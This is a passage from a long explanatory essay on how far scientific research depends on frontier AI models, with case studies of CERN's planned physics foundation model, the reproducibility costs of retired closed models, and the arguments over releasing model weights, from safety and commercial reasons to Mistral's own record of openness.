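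### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Most of the successes above came from tasks with clear standards. A computer can check a proof, and a laboratory can measure whether a protein binds. Much of research has no such standard. Epoch AI tried to test models on that part in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published on 17 November 2026. The group gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees.

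None of the six met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempts and were poor at identifying the key findings. They also chose their own output over better work by people.

These weaknesses are similar to the ones physicists described, and they make it unlikely that a research group could hand all its work to a frontier model. But a tool can be indispensable without doing the whole job, as telescopes are in astronomy. Epoch's results are stronger evidence against the idea that scientists without the models can't keep pace. Where the hard part of a project is choosing the question and seeing what matters in the results, a careful researcher without a frontier model can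 still do better than a careless one who relies on it. Epoch studies AI, though, so its tasks are only a rough guide to other sciences.

The two leading models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, are roughly tied on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. A scientist who relied on the index to choose between them could still end up with the much worse model for her work.

### Which sciences the claim fits

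In pure mathematics, people competing to settle well-known open problems now seem unable to keep pace without frontier models. For a few results, such as the two conjectures that had stood for about eighty years, the evidence comes close to showing that no progress was possible without the models. Theoretical computer science is in much the same position, because it is just as deductive and OpenAI's October release covered it too. Mathematicians who develop new concepts or work on questions that few others care about are under less pressure.

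Whether theoretical physicists need a frontier model depends on the kind of work they do. Those whose papers consist mainly of long calculations will probably fall behind without one, since rivals can now get a day's worth of expert work from a model for a few dollars. The models are also very useful to those looking for new theories, but nothing yet suggests they are essential.

In the laboratory sciences, the evidence supports the claim that frontier models are very useful, but not that research depends on them. The most important AI is often specialised, as in particle physics at CERN. A biologist with good equipment and no frontier model is better placed than one with a frontier model and nowhere to test its suggestions.

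Mensch's statement about "scientific progress" in general is therefore too broad. In January he told students at École Polytechnique that AI has only a minor role in a whole range of sciences, which is closer to the evidence but understates how widely scientists now use these tools. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's protein experiments, both from November, have since supported the op-ed's claim. If general-purpose models keep overtaking specialised ones, that claim will fit more of biology than it did when he made it.

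## The CERN physics model as a test of the argument

Particle physicists relied on AI long before frontier models existed. Swissinfo reports that CERN could not have discovered the Higgs boson in 2012 without machine learning algorithms, which Maurizio Pierini, now the laboratory's AI lead, calls "something like the great-grandfather" of today's AI. Those algorithms were small and specialised. The model that CERN and Mistral want to build is far more ambitious but also specialised, which limits what its success could show about Mensch's claim.

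### From detector signals to a result

At the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), bunches of protons cross about 40 million times a second in the middle of each large detector. That is far too much to store, so fast electronics and software, which physicists call the trigger, discard almost everything within moments. ATLAS, the largest of the detectors, records on the order of a thousand events a second, according to Scheulen (2025), in *Foundation Models in HEP & ATLAS*. An event is everything the detector picks up from one crossing. Each recorded event then goes through a series of steps:

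1. *Detector signals.* A charged particle leaves small electrical signals, or hits, in thin layers of sensors as it flies outwards. Further out, dense instruments called calorimeters stop most particles and measure the energy they give up.
2. *Tracks and energy deposits.* One algorithm joins the hits into tracks. A magnetic field bends the paths of charged particles, and the straighter the path, the more momentum the particle had. Another algorithm groups neighbouring calorimeter signals into deposits and estimates the energy of each.
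3. *Particle identification.* More algorithms match tracks with deposits. A track that ends in a compact deposit probably belongs to an electron. A similar deposit without a track suggests a photon, and a track that carries on through the calorimeters suggests a muon, a heavier relative of the electron.
4. *Physics objects.* Software gathers sprays of particles into jets and estimates what kind of quark or other particle each jet came from. Neutrinos escape unseen, so the software adds up the sideways momentum of everything else and infers from any imbalance what is missing.
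5. *Analysis.* Physicists select the events that contain the objects they want and compare them with what known physics predicts. To find Higgs bosons that decay into two photons, for example, they calculate what mass of particle could have produced each pair of photons, and look for an excess of pairs at one particular mass.

Everything before the analysis is reconstruction. Physicists also need to know what a collision would look like if a given theory were true, so they simulate it. *Towards a Foundation Model for Jet Physics* (Qu, 2024) explains that simulated collisions go through a simulated detector and then through the same reconstruction software as real ones. Because physicists know which particles were in each simulated collision, they have an almost unlimited supply of correctly labelled examples, which few other sciences have.

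In the lecture *Foundation Models*, CERN researcher Moneta (2026) lists six major tasks on collision data, from classifying jets to correcting measurements for the detector's distortions. Each task now has a separate model, with its own training and computing resources. Algorithms late in the chain also work mostly with the output of earlier ones. If the tracking software joins the wrong hits, the software that identifies particles receives a false track and usually can't go back to the hits to correct it.

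### What one model would replace

The Large Physics Model would take over this whole chain of reconstruction. CERN also wants it to flag unexpected signals and evaluate designs for future detectors. A model that has learned how particles produce signals could help estimate how well an unbuilt detector would detect those particles.

The laboratory has stored about one exabyte (a million terabytes) of experimental data from the LHC. It expects ten times more collisions from the upgraded collider, due to start around 2030. More protons will collide in each crossing, so each event will contain more overlapping tracks, and the right ones will be harder to find. This explains why physicists want better reconstruction, but it doesn't show that they need one large model, since they could keep improving the specialised algorithms, as they have for decades.

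The idea predates the partnership with Mistral. At a CERN meeting in September 2025, Wuchterl proposed a foundation model for reconstruction and analysis with data from CMS, another of the LHC's large detectors (*Large Physics Model*, 2025). At the level of jets, the model would learn from unlabelled data so that differences between simulation and reality would not bias it. CERN's October 2026 announcement mentions only simulated collisions. A model that learns from simulations can learn their mistakes, so physicists will have to check for that before they trust it with real data.

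Pierini gave more detail to Duncombe (2026) for the Physics Today article *CERN unveils plans for AI foundation model to tackle particle physics*. The project will start with a model of jets and then try to extend it to whole events. If that works, he said, the model's representation of an event could be "the starting point of every analysis". He compared the model's complexity with that of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which had 175 billion parameters. Duncombe also gives a figure of 1 trillion to 10 trillion tokens, presumably for the training data. Pierini called the project "high-risk, high-gain" and said that CERN would have to invest heavily in something that might not work.

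Sascha Caron, the Nikhef physicist who spoke in Dublin that week, is more confident. He told Duncombe that CERN could build one of the biggest scientific AI models right now. Caron is a member of the ATLAS experiment but not directly involved in the project. Nikhef reports that in Dublin he described automating the whole analysis chain in a single process as a possible next step for AI in the field.

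Duncombe calls the model FLARE, a name CERN did not use in its announcement. NEWSru.co.il's *CERN и Mistral разрабатывают специальную модель ИИ для изучения элементарных частиц* (2026), an Israeli news report in Russian, was already using the name on 18 October, three days after the announcement, without giving a source for it. The name probably comes from the project itself, since Duncombe interviewed Pierini. The capitals suggest an acronym, but neither article says what it stands for.

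Barman, Caron and colleagues had already used the term "Large Physics Model" in *Large Physics Models* (2025), for physics-specific AI that builds on large language models. That earlier use may be why Nikhef, where Caron works, described the CERN project as a model that would also learn from publications and theory.

### Earlier collider models

OmniLearned is one of at least three models that predate CERN's "first foundation model for collider physics". Four days after the announcement, Netzwoche's *CERN und Mistral planen KI-Modell zur Analyse von Teilchenkollisionen* (2026) pointed out that a University of Hamburg team had presented OmniJet-α, a foundation model that simulates and classifies jets, in 2024. OmniLearned's predecessor, OmniLearn, also dates from 2024. It has only two million parameters, but *A Method to Simultaneously Facilitate All Jet Physics Tasks* (2025) shows that it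 gave faster or more accurate results on eight datasets other than its training dataset. *Solving Key Challenges in Collider Physics with Foundation Models* (2024) applied it to three practical problems, including the number of detailed simulations that physicists need. Bhimji, Harris and colleagues used more than a billion jets to train OmniLearned (*OmniLearned*, 2025).

Some of the earlier models go beyond jets. *Foundation model for particle collision data analysis* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from January, introduced EveNet, which works on whole events. In November, *OmniX* (Hallin, Kasieczka and Rose, 2026) presented a single model for both jets and events. After training on both, it did at least as well as otherwise equivalent models trained on only one. That is encouraging for CERN, whose plan depends on moving from jets to events.

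| Model | What it works on | Training data | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniLearn | Single jets | One public set of simulated jets | The method and the trained model |
| OmniLearned | Single jets | More than a billion jets | Software for accessing all the datasets and models |
| EveNet | Whole events, after reconstruction | 500 million simulated collisions | The model, weights and pretraining data |
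| Large Physics Model (planned) | Jets, then whole events | Billions of simulated collisions | Not announced |

CERN's plan is still broader, because EveNet can't start until ordinary software has reconstructed an event. If CERN's project never extends beyond jets, though, the laboratory will have built a very large model of a kind that has existed since 2024.

### What EveNet achieved

EveNet is the best available guide to what CERN might gain, because its developers tested it on several analyses. They simulated about three billion collisions and kept 500 million. In the first stage of training, the model learned to fill in objects that had been hidden from the events. In the second, it also learned to identify the process that produced an event and to work out the momentum of particles that the detector missed. Hsu and colleagues then compared it with an identical network that started from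 random weights, which is the test that *Foundation models for high-energy physics* requires a foundation model to pass.

One analysis was a search for Higgs bosons that decay into two hypothetical light particles, each of which decays into a pair of bottom quarks. The signal is hard to see because ordinary collisions also often produce four bottom-quark jets. S/√B is a rough measure of how clearly the signal stands out, where S is the number of signal events and B is the number of background events. The square root appears because random fluctuations in the background grow with the square root of its size. A filter that keeps half the signal and 1% of the background multiplies this measure by 0.5/√0.01, or 5.

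EveNet's filter multiplied S/√B by 4.1, compared with 1.6 for the identical network without pretraining and 1.4 for SPANet, a leading specialised model. S/√B also grows with the square root of the number of collisions, so physicists using SPANet would need (4.1/1.4)², or about 8.6, times as many collisions to see the signal equally clearly. That is nearly the tenfold increase CERN expects from upgrading the collider. The comparison favours EveNet because it uses simulated events with one assumed mass for the new particle and ignores every source of error except chance, but it still shows why physicists take these models seriously.

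The model also worked on real collisions. Hsu and colleagues used it to search public CMS data from 2016 for the upsilon, a particle known since the 1970s, under conditions where the background usually hides it. Physicists measure the strength of a finding in sigmas and conventionally require five to claim a discovery. EveNet reached 7.6, compared with 6.4 in an earlier published search. Without pretraining, the same network reached only 1.5, a result that chance alone would produce about once in 15 attempts.

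Pretraining helped much less when there was plenty of data for the task. In a measurement of quantum correlations between pairs of top quarks, EveNet's uncertainty with a small training set was 3.88%, compared with 5.58% for the untrained copy. With the largest training set, EveNet's uncertainty was 3.33%, compared with 3.44% to 3.55% for the versions with less or no pretraining. In a search for heavy new particles, EveNet beat TabPFN, a general-purpose foundation model for tabular data, by only about 10% on average. TabPFN worked from quantities that physicists had chosen by hand.

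No LHC experiment has yet relied on EveNet for a new result. Hsu and colleagues write that it does not fully account for uncertainties in the detector or the theory, and that they have not tested it where simulation and reality differ substantially. Its pretraining simulations also left out overlapping collisions, which will be a bigger problem after the upgrade.

The model, its weights and its pretraining data are all public, according to Frontier's *Foundation model for particle collision data analysis* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks new research. Pretraining took on the order of 100,000 hours of processor time on 512 graphics chips, or about eight days if they all ran at once. Adapting the model to the analyses described here took between one and 16 chips. A small university group could afford the adaptation but not the pretraining. This is good evidence for Mensch's second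 point, at least in particle physics, because publishing the weights lets many groups use a model that only one group had to pretrain.

### What success would show about frontier models

EveNet came from universities and public laboratories, and it is thousands of times smaller than GPT-3. A successful Large Physics Model might show that collider physicists also need something much bigger. But because that model would be specialised, its success would not show that they need a frontier model. It would support Mensch's first premise only in part, as evidence that large-scale AI matters to a science. Its failure would not refute him either, since general-purpose models might be helping the same physicists with their calculations and code.

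The two kinds of model have much in common. EveNet uses a version of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and both kinds go through pretraining and run on the same sort of chips. In its AI strategy for 2026 to 2030, CERN plans to buy services or work with outside computing centres where it lacks advanced hardware. Staff can also move between the two kinds of work. The more than 30 people who came to Mistral from Emmi AI joined its science and applied AI teams, according to The Next Web's *Mistral launches Industrial Engineering AI with Airbus, BMW and EDF*. CERN says Mistral brings expertise in training large models, and Pierini told Duncombe that no other European company is at its level.

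A defender of Mensch could therefore argue that science needs the companies that build frontier models, even when scientists use specialised models. That is plausible for a project of this size. But openness would then have to include knowledge of how to train a very large network without wasting months of computing. CERN has little use for a language model's weights in building its own model and would gain much more from this knowledge. Companies keep much of it private. CERN is getting it through an agreement with one company, which doesn't help physics laboratories without such a partner.

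### What CERN and Mistral have promised to share

Porcari, CERN's information chief, spoke of AI capabilities that can "be shared", but CERN's announcement contains no licence and no commitment to publish the weights, the simulated collisions or the training code. It also doesn't specify who would own the model or whether Mistral could use it commercially. Reuters reported no such terms either. NEWSru.co.il went further than Porcari, reporting that CERN wants the system to be available to the whole scientific community.

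CERN's AI strategy commits it to favouring open science and the open-source release of software and datasets "while protecting critical assets and data". That commitment does not mention model weights, and a model that cost a great deal to train could easily count as a critical asset. The same passage favours partnerships that give CERN's member states a return on their investment and strengthen their technological sovereignty. A government that wants an advantage for Europe may not want to give the weights to everyone. But the strategy also requires the AI methods that CERN uses in science to be reproducible, and outside physicists would struggle to reproduce a result without the model that produced it.

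Mistral has been more specific about another physics model. Mistral AI's *Mistral Crash Dynamics (Crashtral)* introduces a model that predicts how a car's structure deforms in a frontal impact, and commits the company to releasing the weights in January 2027. Mistral could make a similar promise about the Large Physics Model without the safety worries that surround general-purpose models. If the partners keep the weights private, the reasons are most likely commercial or political.

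They still have to negotiate the agreements that would settle this. Physicists can already download OmniLearn and EveNet, so a closed Large Physics Model would be a step backwards for openness in their field, however well it worked.

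## What closed models withhold from science, and why companies close them

People who complain that a company keeps its advances closed could mean that it withholds a model's weights, its training methods and data, or what the model has found. They could also mean that it refuses to let some people use the model. CERN and Mistral, for example, could publish the weights of the Large Physics Model but still withhold the simulated collisions and the training code.

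| What the company does | What a scientist can no longer do |
|---|---|
| Withholds the weights | Keep an exact version, look inside it, retrain it |
| Withholds the training methods and data | Check what the model had already seen, or rebuild it with one thing changed |
| Restricts who may use the model | Put questions to it at all |
| Withholds findings | Check a result or build on it |

### Rerunning a study after the model has gone

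A researcher who publishes a study done with a closed model depends on the company that owns it to keep that version running. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026), Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues measured how often companies retire models. They searched PubMed, an index of biomedical research, for papers from 2022 to March 2026 and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify the language models named in the abstracts. For the 50 most common models, they looked up when the company had retired each one or planned to.

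They found 8,931 mentions of models in 5,242 papers. Closed commercial models with published version histories made up 77.7% of the mentions, and open-weight models 12.2%. In 41.6% of the mentions, the company had retired the model before the paper was published or would retire it within two years afterward. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.5 in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025. A third of the 172 papers that name it were published after that.

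Wolfrath and colleagues counted retirements but did not rerun any studies. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues tried to rerun some in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025). Of 85 articles from two software engineering conferences in 2024, 18 used OpenAI's models and seemed to provide the necessary code and data. Only five of the 18 were complete enough to run. The team partly reproduced the results of two and could not reproduce those of the other three.

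Closed models only partly explain that. Thirteen of the studies failed because their authors had left something out, and open weights would not have helped. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so even an unchanged model can answer the same prompt differently. OpenAI promises that a fixed version of a model will not change, but Angermeir and colleagues point out that nobody has clearly shown how far this is true in practice. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) reports that since 2023 researchers have become better at publishing code that runs, but that problems with accessing models and identifying their exact versions have increased because researchers rely more on closed services.

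Models can become unavailable within months. For *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), researchers revisited their own study, in which they had tested models between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, ten of the fifteen models they had named were no longer available from the services they had used. The raw outputs survived, so other people could check the analysis but not regenerate the answers. The missing models apparently included some from DeepSeek and Zhipu (Z.ai), which publish the weights of many of their models. A researcher can therefore lose access to a rented open-weight model just as suddenly, but she can download the weights and run them elsewhere if she can afford the machines.

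When a company withdraws a model, the effect on a study depends on what the study claims. If a paper reports that GPT-4 diagnosed 80% of cases correctly, the finding is about GPT-4 itself, so nobody can check it directly once the model is unavailable. If researchers only used GPT-4 to generate a recipe for a compound, chemists can still test the recipe.

With the weights, researchers can also record what happens inside a network while it answers a question, change one part, and see how the answer changes. A company's online service normally gives them only the answer. Having the weights also lets researchers retrain the network. In the Higgs search described earlier, EveNet did far better when it started from its pretrained weights than from random ones. That difference is a fair measure of what a physics group loses when it can't get a pretrained model.

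For work that must stay reproducible, Wolfrath and colleagues recommend using open-weight models and archiving the weights with the paper. A company with closed models could similarly publish the weights of each version when it retires that version. The retired version would no longer earn money, but rivals might still learn something about newer versions from its design, and any dangerous abilities it has would remain.

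### Training methods and data

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reports that developers' average score in an annual rating of how much they disclose about their models fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the fall may reflect changes to the index, which added questions and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing they used for training, and what happens once people start using the models. Developers of open models scored above average as a group, so releasing weights and explaining methods tend to go together, but a company can do one without the other.

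Secrecy about training data makes test results hard to interpret. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 medical exam questions correctly, and 60 of the questions were in its training data. If it remembered the answers to those 60, it got 30 of the other 40 right. The figure a hospital should care about is this 75% score on unfamiliar questions, but nobody outside the company can calculate it with confidence without access to the training data.

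Keeping methods secret harms science more slowly. EveNet and modern language models share the transformer design, which Google researchers published in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. If Google had kept the design secret, particle physicists would have had to wait for somebody else to invent it. This is the best historical support for Mensch's complaint, because publication helped scientists in fields the inventors had not been thinking about.

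But few scientists could do much with the complete recipe for a frontier model. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks open models only partly address the concentration of economic power in AI, because people still need computing power to train and run them. He has an interest in saying so, but most university departments do lack that computing power.

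### Who may use the model

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking for general release. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access only to selected organisations so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Leicht (2026) writes in *L’IA ne sera pas l’abondance, mais la rareté* that the list of partners was very short and entirely American. When OpenAI then limited the release of a comparable model, GPT-5.5-cyber, Leicht became convinced that the Mythos restriction was neither an accident nor a marketing trick.

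Two months later the US government restricted access much more abruptly. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use. On 12 June it received an export-control directive that, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, required it to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying. The suspension lasted 18 days, according to Huxiu's *造，还是投降？* (2026), a Chinese article about European AI policy.

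The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned businesses that such an order can also cover "deemed exports", which occur when a foreign employee uses a controlled model, even indirectly through a company's internal tools. Universities have the same problem, so an American physics department might have to bar its foreign doctoral students from using a model that their American colleagues use.

*TheoPhysEval*, the physics test discussed earlier, gives a rough idea of what scientists lose when they are shut out of a model. A physicist who lost access to GPT-6 Astra would have to use something like the best open-weight model in that comparison, which solved little more than half as many problems. If she had been using the open model all along, she would still have it, since no government can switch off a copy on her own computer.

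Leicht expects access to become more unequal. American security agencies would see a new model first, then trusted American companies, then businesses that pass strict identity checks. Everyone else would get full access only when the next generation was already going through the same process. He doesn't say where universities would come, but a laboratory in Nairobi or Lyon would presumably be near the end. *Science, common goods and digital sovereignty* raises a related worry about researchers in low- and middle-income countries, and argues that regulation alone cannot secure their place in science. It proposes that international scientific bodies build AI infrastructure that researchers own together, citing CERN as one precedent.

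### A public proof from an unreleased model

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published an internal Claude model's solution to the invariant subspace problem. *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (Antipov, 2026) reported the next day that the paper is only five pages long. Anthropic withheld the model but published the result in full, so the case shows how much open results can achieve without an open model.

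The problem concerns operators, which are rules that turn one vector into another while respecting addition and scaling. In a complex vector space with a finite number of dimensions (at least two), every operator has some line whose vectors it may stretch but never moves off the line. Mathematicians wanted to know whether something similar is true in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, such as the space of endless lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum.

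In such a space an operator *T* may not keep any line in place, so the question also covers larger subspaces. A subspace *M* is invariant if *T* sends every vector in *M* to a vector in *M*. It must also be closed, which means that if vectors in *M* approach a limit, that limit is in *M* too. The zero vector alone and the whole space don't count. One example uses the operator that shifts every list one place to the right and puts a zero in front. The lists that begin with a zero form an invariant subspace, because they still begin with a zero after the shift.

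An operator *T* has no such subspace exactly when, for every non-zero vector *x*, sums of multiples of *x*, *Tx*, *T*²*x* and so on can get as close as one likes to every vector in the space. Claude constructed an operator with this property. Per Enflo and Charles Read had built examples in the 1980s for other infinite-dimensional spaces, but not for Hilbert spaces. The new proof contradicts two papers posted in 2023, one by Enflo and one by Charles Neville, each claiming that every operator on a separable Hilbert space has an invariant subspace.

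Readers don't have to trust Anthropic about any of this, because the company also published a version of the proof in Lean, which a computer can check. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem on ℓ²* (2026), by the website Go Check Yourself, describes how the site rebuilt the proof from the source files and ran it through three separate checking programs. The site also compared the formal statement with the original problem, because a computer will confirm a correct proof even if it proves the wrong theorem. When the site removed the requirement that the subspace be closed, which makes the statement false, the proof no longer passed.

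Mathematicians also need to understand the construction. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) argues that the product of mathematical work is human understanding, and that theorems and proofs are only a residue. By that standard, Cătălin Badea's published step-by-step explanation did a good deal to open up the result. Public access alone doesn't help much when a paper is hard to follow. In August, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a paper of nearly 100 pages, written with Claude, about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere. Quanta Magazine quotes the Stanford geometer Mohammed Abouzaid calling it "so poorly written".

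Mathematicians still can't ask the model follow-up questions, such as which operators do have invariant subspaces and whether Claude's construction works elsewhere. They can pursue these questions with the published ideas, but only Anthropic can also use the model that produced them. Anthropic therefore has a head start on the problems its paper raises, and it decides which other problems to give the model.

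A finished proof also doesn't show how many attempts failed, how many other famous problems the model tried without success, or how much people helped. A company can publish that information without releasing the model. For a different result, a new lower bound connected with the Riemann zeta function, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased Claude model had produced 31 million tokens over two sessions, and it published Claude's explanation of how it reached the result. At a hypothetical $50 per million tokens, that output would cost about $1,550, which many mathematics departments could afford. But researchers would have to examine the model to test whether Claude's explanation matches what happened inside it.

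For mathematics as a body of knowledge, then, the open proof provides nearly everything. Withholding the model hurts mathematicians who want to compete and people who study AI. In few other sciences would publishing the result be enough. If an unreleased model predicted which patients would respond to a drug, doctors would need a clinical trial to confirm the prediction, because no computer could certify it. Without the model, they also couldn't apply it to new patients.

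### The case for closing models

The safety argument for withholding a model's weights is that a company can release them later but cannot take them back once they are out. If Anthropic was too cautious with Mythos Preview in April, the result was a delay of about two months, until it released Fable 5 with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. A company that is unsure how dangerous a model is therefore has good reason to wait.

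*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Finding a flaw means noticing that a program mishandles something, and exploiting it means turning that mistake into a working attack. Defenders mainly need to find flaws to fix them, while attackers can use already public flaws on any computer whose owner hasn't installed the fix. A model that mostly improves exploitation is therefore likely to help attackers more at first, which supports the restriction, although the review also suggests that some of the alarm was excessive.

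Amodei set out his general position in July, when American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared an open letter, signed by Meta and Microsoft, that opposed such a ban. Huang claimed that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). Amodei replied three days later (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026).

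In the post on Anthropic's website, he wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open models would do nothing about misuse, because the people likely to misuse a model are not legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale copying of models, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He welcomed proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

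He disagreed with the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He wanted rigorous testing to settle such questions.

This is more moderate than Mensch's charge in June, reported by franceinfo, that safety warnings serve to protect monopolies. But the tests would be harder on developers of open-weight models. If a closed model gives dangerous answers about viruses, its owner can add a filter, watch for suspicious users and take the test again. The developer of an open-weight model can't rely on a filter that users can remove. Amodei mentions research into training methods that might make open models safer, but until such methods work well, his rule would keep some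 open models off the market while similar closed ones went on sale. That may be the right outcome if the danger is real, though it would also benefit Anthropic.

Companies' other reason for closing models is money. Leicht points out that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. He asks how a developer can earn back its research costs if a rival can do this in only six months. Suppose a model costs €1 billion to train and earns €150 million a month, after running costs, while the developer keeps its lead. If the lead lasts six months, the developer earns €900 million and never recovers its investment. If it lasts a year, the developer earns €1.8 billion. If the developer publishes the weights on the first day, any cloud company can offer the same model at close to the cost of running it, so the lead is worth very little.

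Distillation also explains why companies that withhold a model's weights then restrict its use. A rival can distil a model from a large number of its answers, without the weights, so the owner has to monitor who is using it. Leicht adds that computing power is scarce and that each new customer for a frontier model uses a lot of it. That gives a company a reason to ration its own service, but it is an argument for releasing weights, because outsiders could then run the model on their own chips.

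None of these arguments justifies every kind of secrecy. The safety argument applies to models with dangerous abilities, and the financial one gets weaker as a model ages. Neither justifies refusing to tell a medical researcher whether a particular exam was in the training data.

### LeCun's reply

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who teaches at New York University and co-founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, attacked Amodei on 22 November 2026. He was responding to a video from about three years earlier in which Amodei warned members of Congress about open weights. Le Monde Informatique's *Yann LeCun accuse le patron d'Anthropic de vouloir freiner les modèles d'IA* (2026) reports that LeCun accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers for years to win restrictions on open models. LeCun called this a new form of "medieval obscurantism" and compared it to a ban on printing in Arabic,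 which he attributed to Ottoman rulers who, he said, wanted to keep control of religious doctrine.

The comparison works as a warning that when a few people control who may use a new way of spreading knowledge, they can easily mistake their own interests for public safety. Readers who never get the books can't prove what they have lost. In June, scientists outside the United States had some reason to feel like those readers.

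A frontier model may be able to do much of the work of writing and running an attack on a hospital's computers, which a printed book can't do. LeCun's analogy leaves out this difference, and Amodei's argument depends on it. LeCun's criticism also fits the old video better than the July post, which opposes a ban. A reply to the post would have to show either that the tests are unnecessary or that the company asking for them would have too much influence over how they work, and the second seems easier to defend.

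### When openness can wait

Cryptographers have long had to deal with findings that are dangerous to publish. They usually compromise by telling the people who can fix a weakness first and everyone else later. Anthropic and OpenAI faced that choice in November and December 2026.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography by an internal Claude model. Lattice cryptography is meant to resist quantum computers. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and the security of these systems depends on how hard it is to solve certain problems about grids with hundreds of dimensions. Three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes an attack that uses a quantum algorithm to solve certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. Such a running time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size *n*, but much more slowly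 than exponentially. For example, when *n* is 1,024, an algorithm that takes 2 to the power (log₂ *n*)² steps needs 2¹⁰⁰ steps, compared with 2¹⁰²⁴ for one that takes 2ⁿ.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break the two US standards that rely on lattices. The panel expects the attack to improve and advised organisations to keep moving to the new systems. Anthropic could publish this work with little immediate risk, and doing so lets cryptographers design around the attack while there is time.

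OpenAI and Anthropic had also told the US government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which both breaks and protects codes, had asked them to pause their cryptography research. The two companies did not announce a pause in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* on 5 December. They said they had restricted access to these findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

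Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, took a position between secrecy and immediate publication in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*. She argued that researchers should disclose discoveries carefully but not slow their work, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If another team may find the same weakness next month, stopping the research only leaves defenders less informed.

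People who favour open science can accept delay on these terms because somebody is working on a repair, and publication can follow once it is in place. But even during a short delay, people who don't know about the weakness keep sending encrypted messages, which an eavesdropper can store and read once the attack works. The longer the companies wait, the harder it is to justify not telling other cryptographers.

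This compromise doesn't transfer easily to models. Programmers can repair a broken encryption system, but they can't repair the human body in the same way if a model can help design a virus, so a delay in releasing such a model might have no natural end. The compromise works better for models whose main danger is hacking, and the release of Mythos Preview roughly followed it, with defenders getting access first.

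### Which kinds of closure Mensch's criticism reaches

The criticism is strongest against secrecy about training methods and data. Some methods might help a hostile government build a better weapon, but that doesn't justify hiding whether a benchmark was in a model's training data. Scientists need that information to interpret their results with any model. The criticism applies equally to Mistral where it keeps the same things secret.

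Mensch's argument against withholding weights succeeds for retired models and for models without dangerous abilities, because withholding them prevents scientists from rerunning and adapting the models and does little for public safety. The argument is much weaker for the newest general-purpose models. Mensch would have to show that the benefit to science outweighs an irreversible risk, and calling the models indispensable doesn't show that.

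Mensch is right to object when companies withhold findings, unless publication would cause harm that a delay could prevent. There are few obvious examples of such withholding in mathematics, because OpenAI and Anthropic have published their most famous results. Withholding the cryptography findings, which became publicly known only after his op-ed, is defensible while people are working on repairs.

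Restrictions on use do the most immediate damage to a scientist's work, but the companies aren't always responsible for them. Anthropic chose to limit Mythos Preview in April and had reasonable grounds. The US government issued the June order that cut off foreign researchers, so complaints about that order should go to the government.

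## How open Mistral's own models are

Mistral publishes the weights of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, but not the data it used for training. The weights were not yet public on 15 October, when Le Monde ran Mensch's criticism of companies that keep their advances closed. Mistral released them two weeks later. Since 2023, it has made some models free for any use and others free for research only, and it has kept the rest closed.

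### From Mistral 7B to Large 3

Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell it on a few simple conditions, such as keeping the copyright notice. The company has released open models ever since (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). But it has also withheld some models, including some of its best at the time.

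| Date | Model | Weights | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Mistral 7B | Public | Apache 2.0 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | Withheld | Paid service |
| July 2024 | Mistral Large 2 | Public | Research and non-commercial use |
| October 2024 | Ministral 3B | Withheld | Commercial agreement |
| May 2025 | Mistral Medium 3 | Withheld | Paid service, or a private copy for customers |
| December 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | Public | Apache 2.0 |
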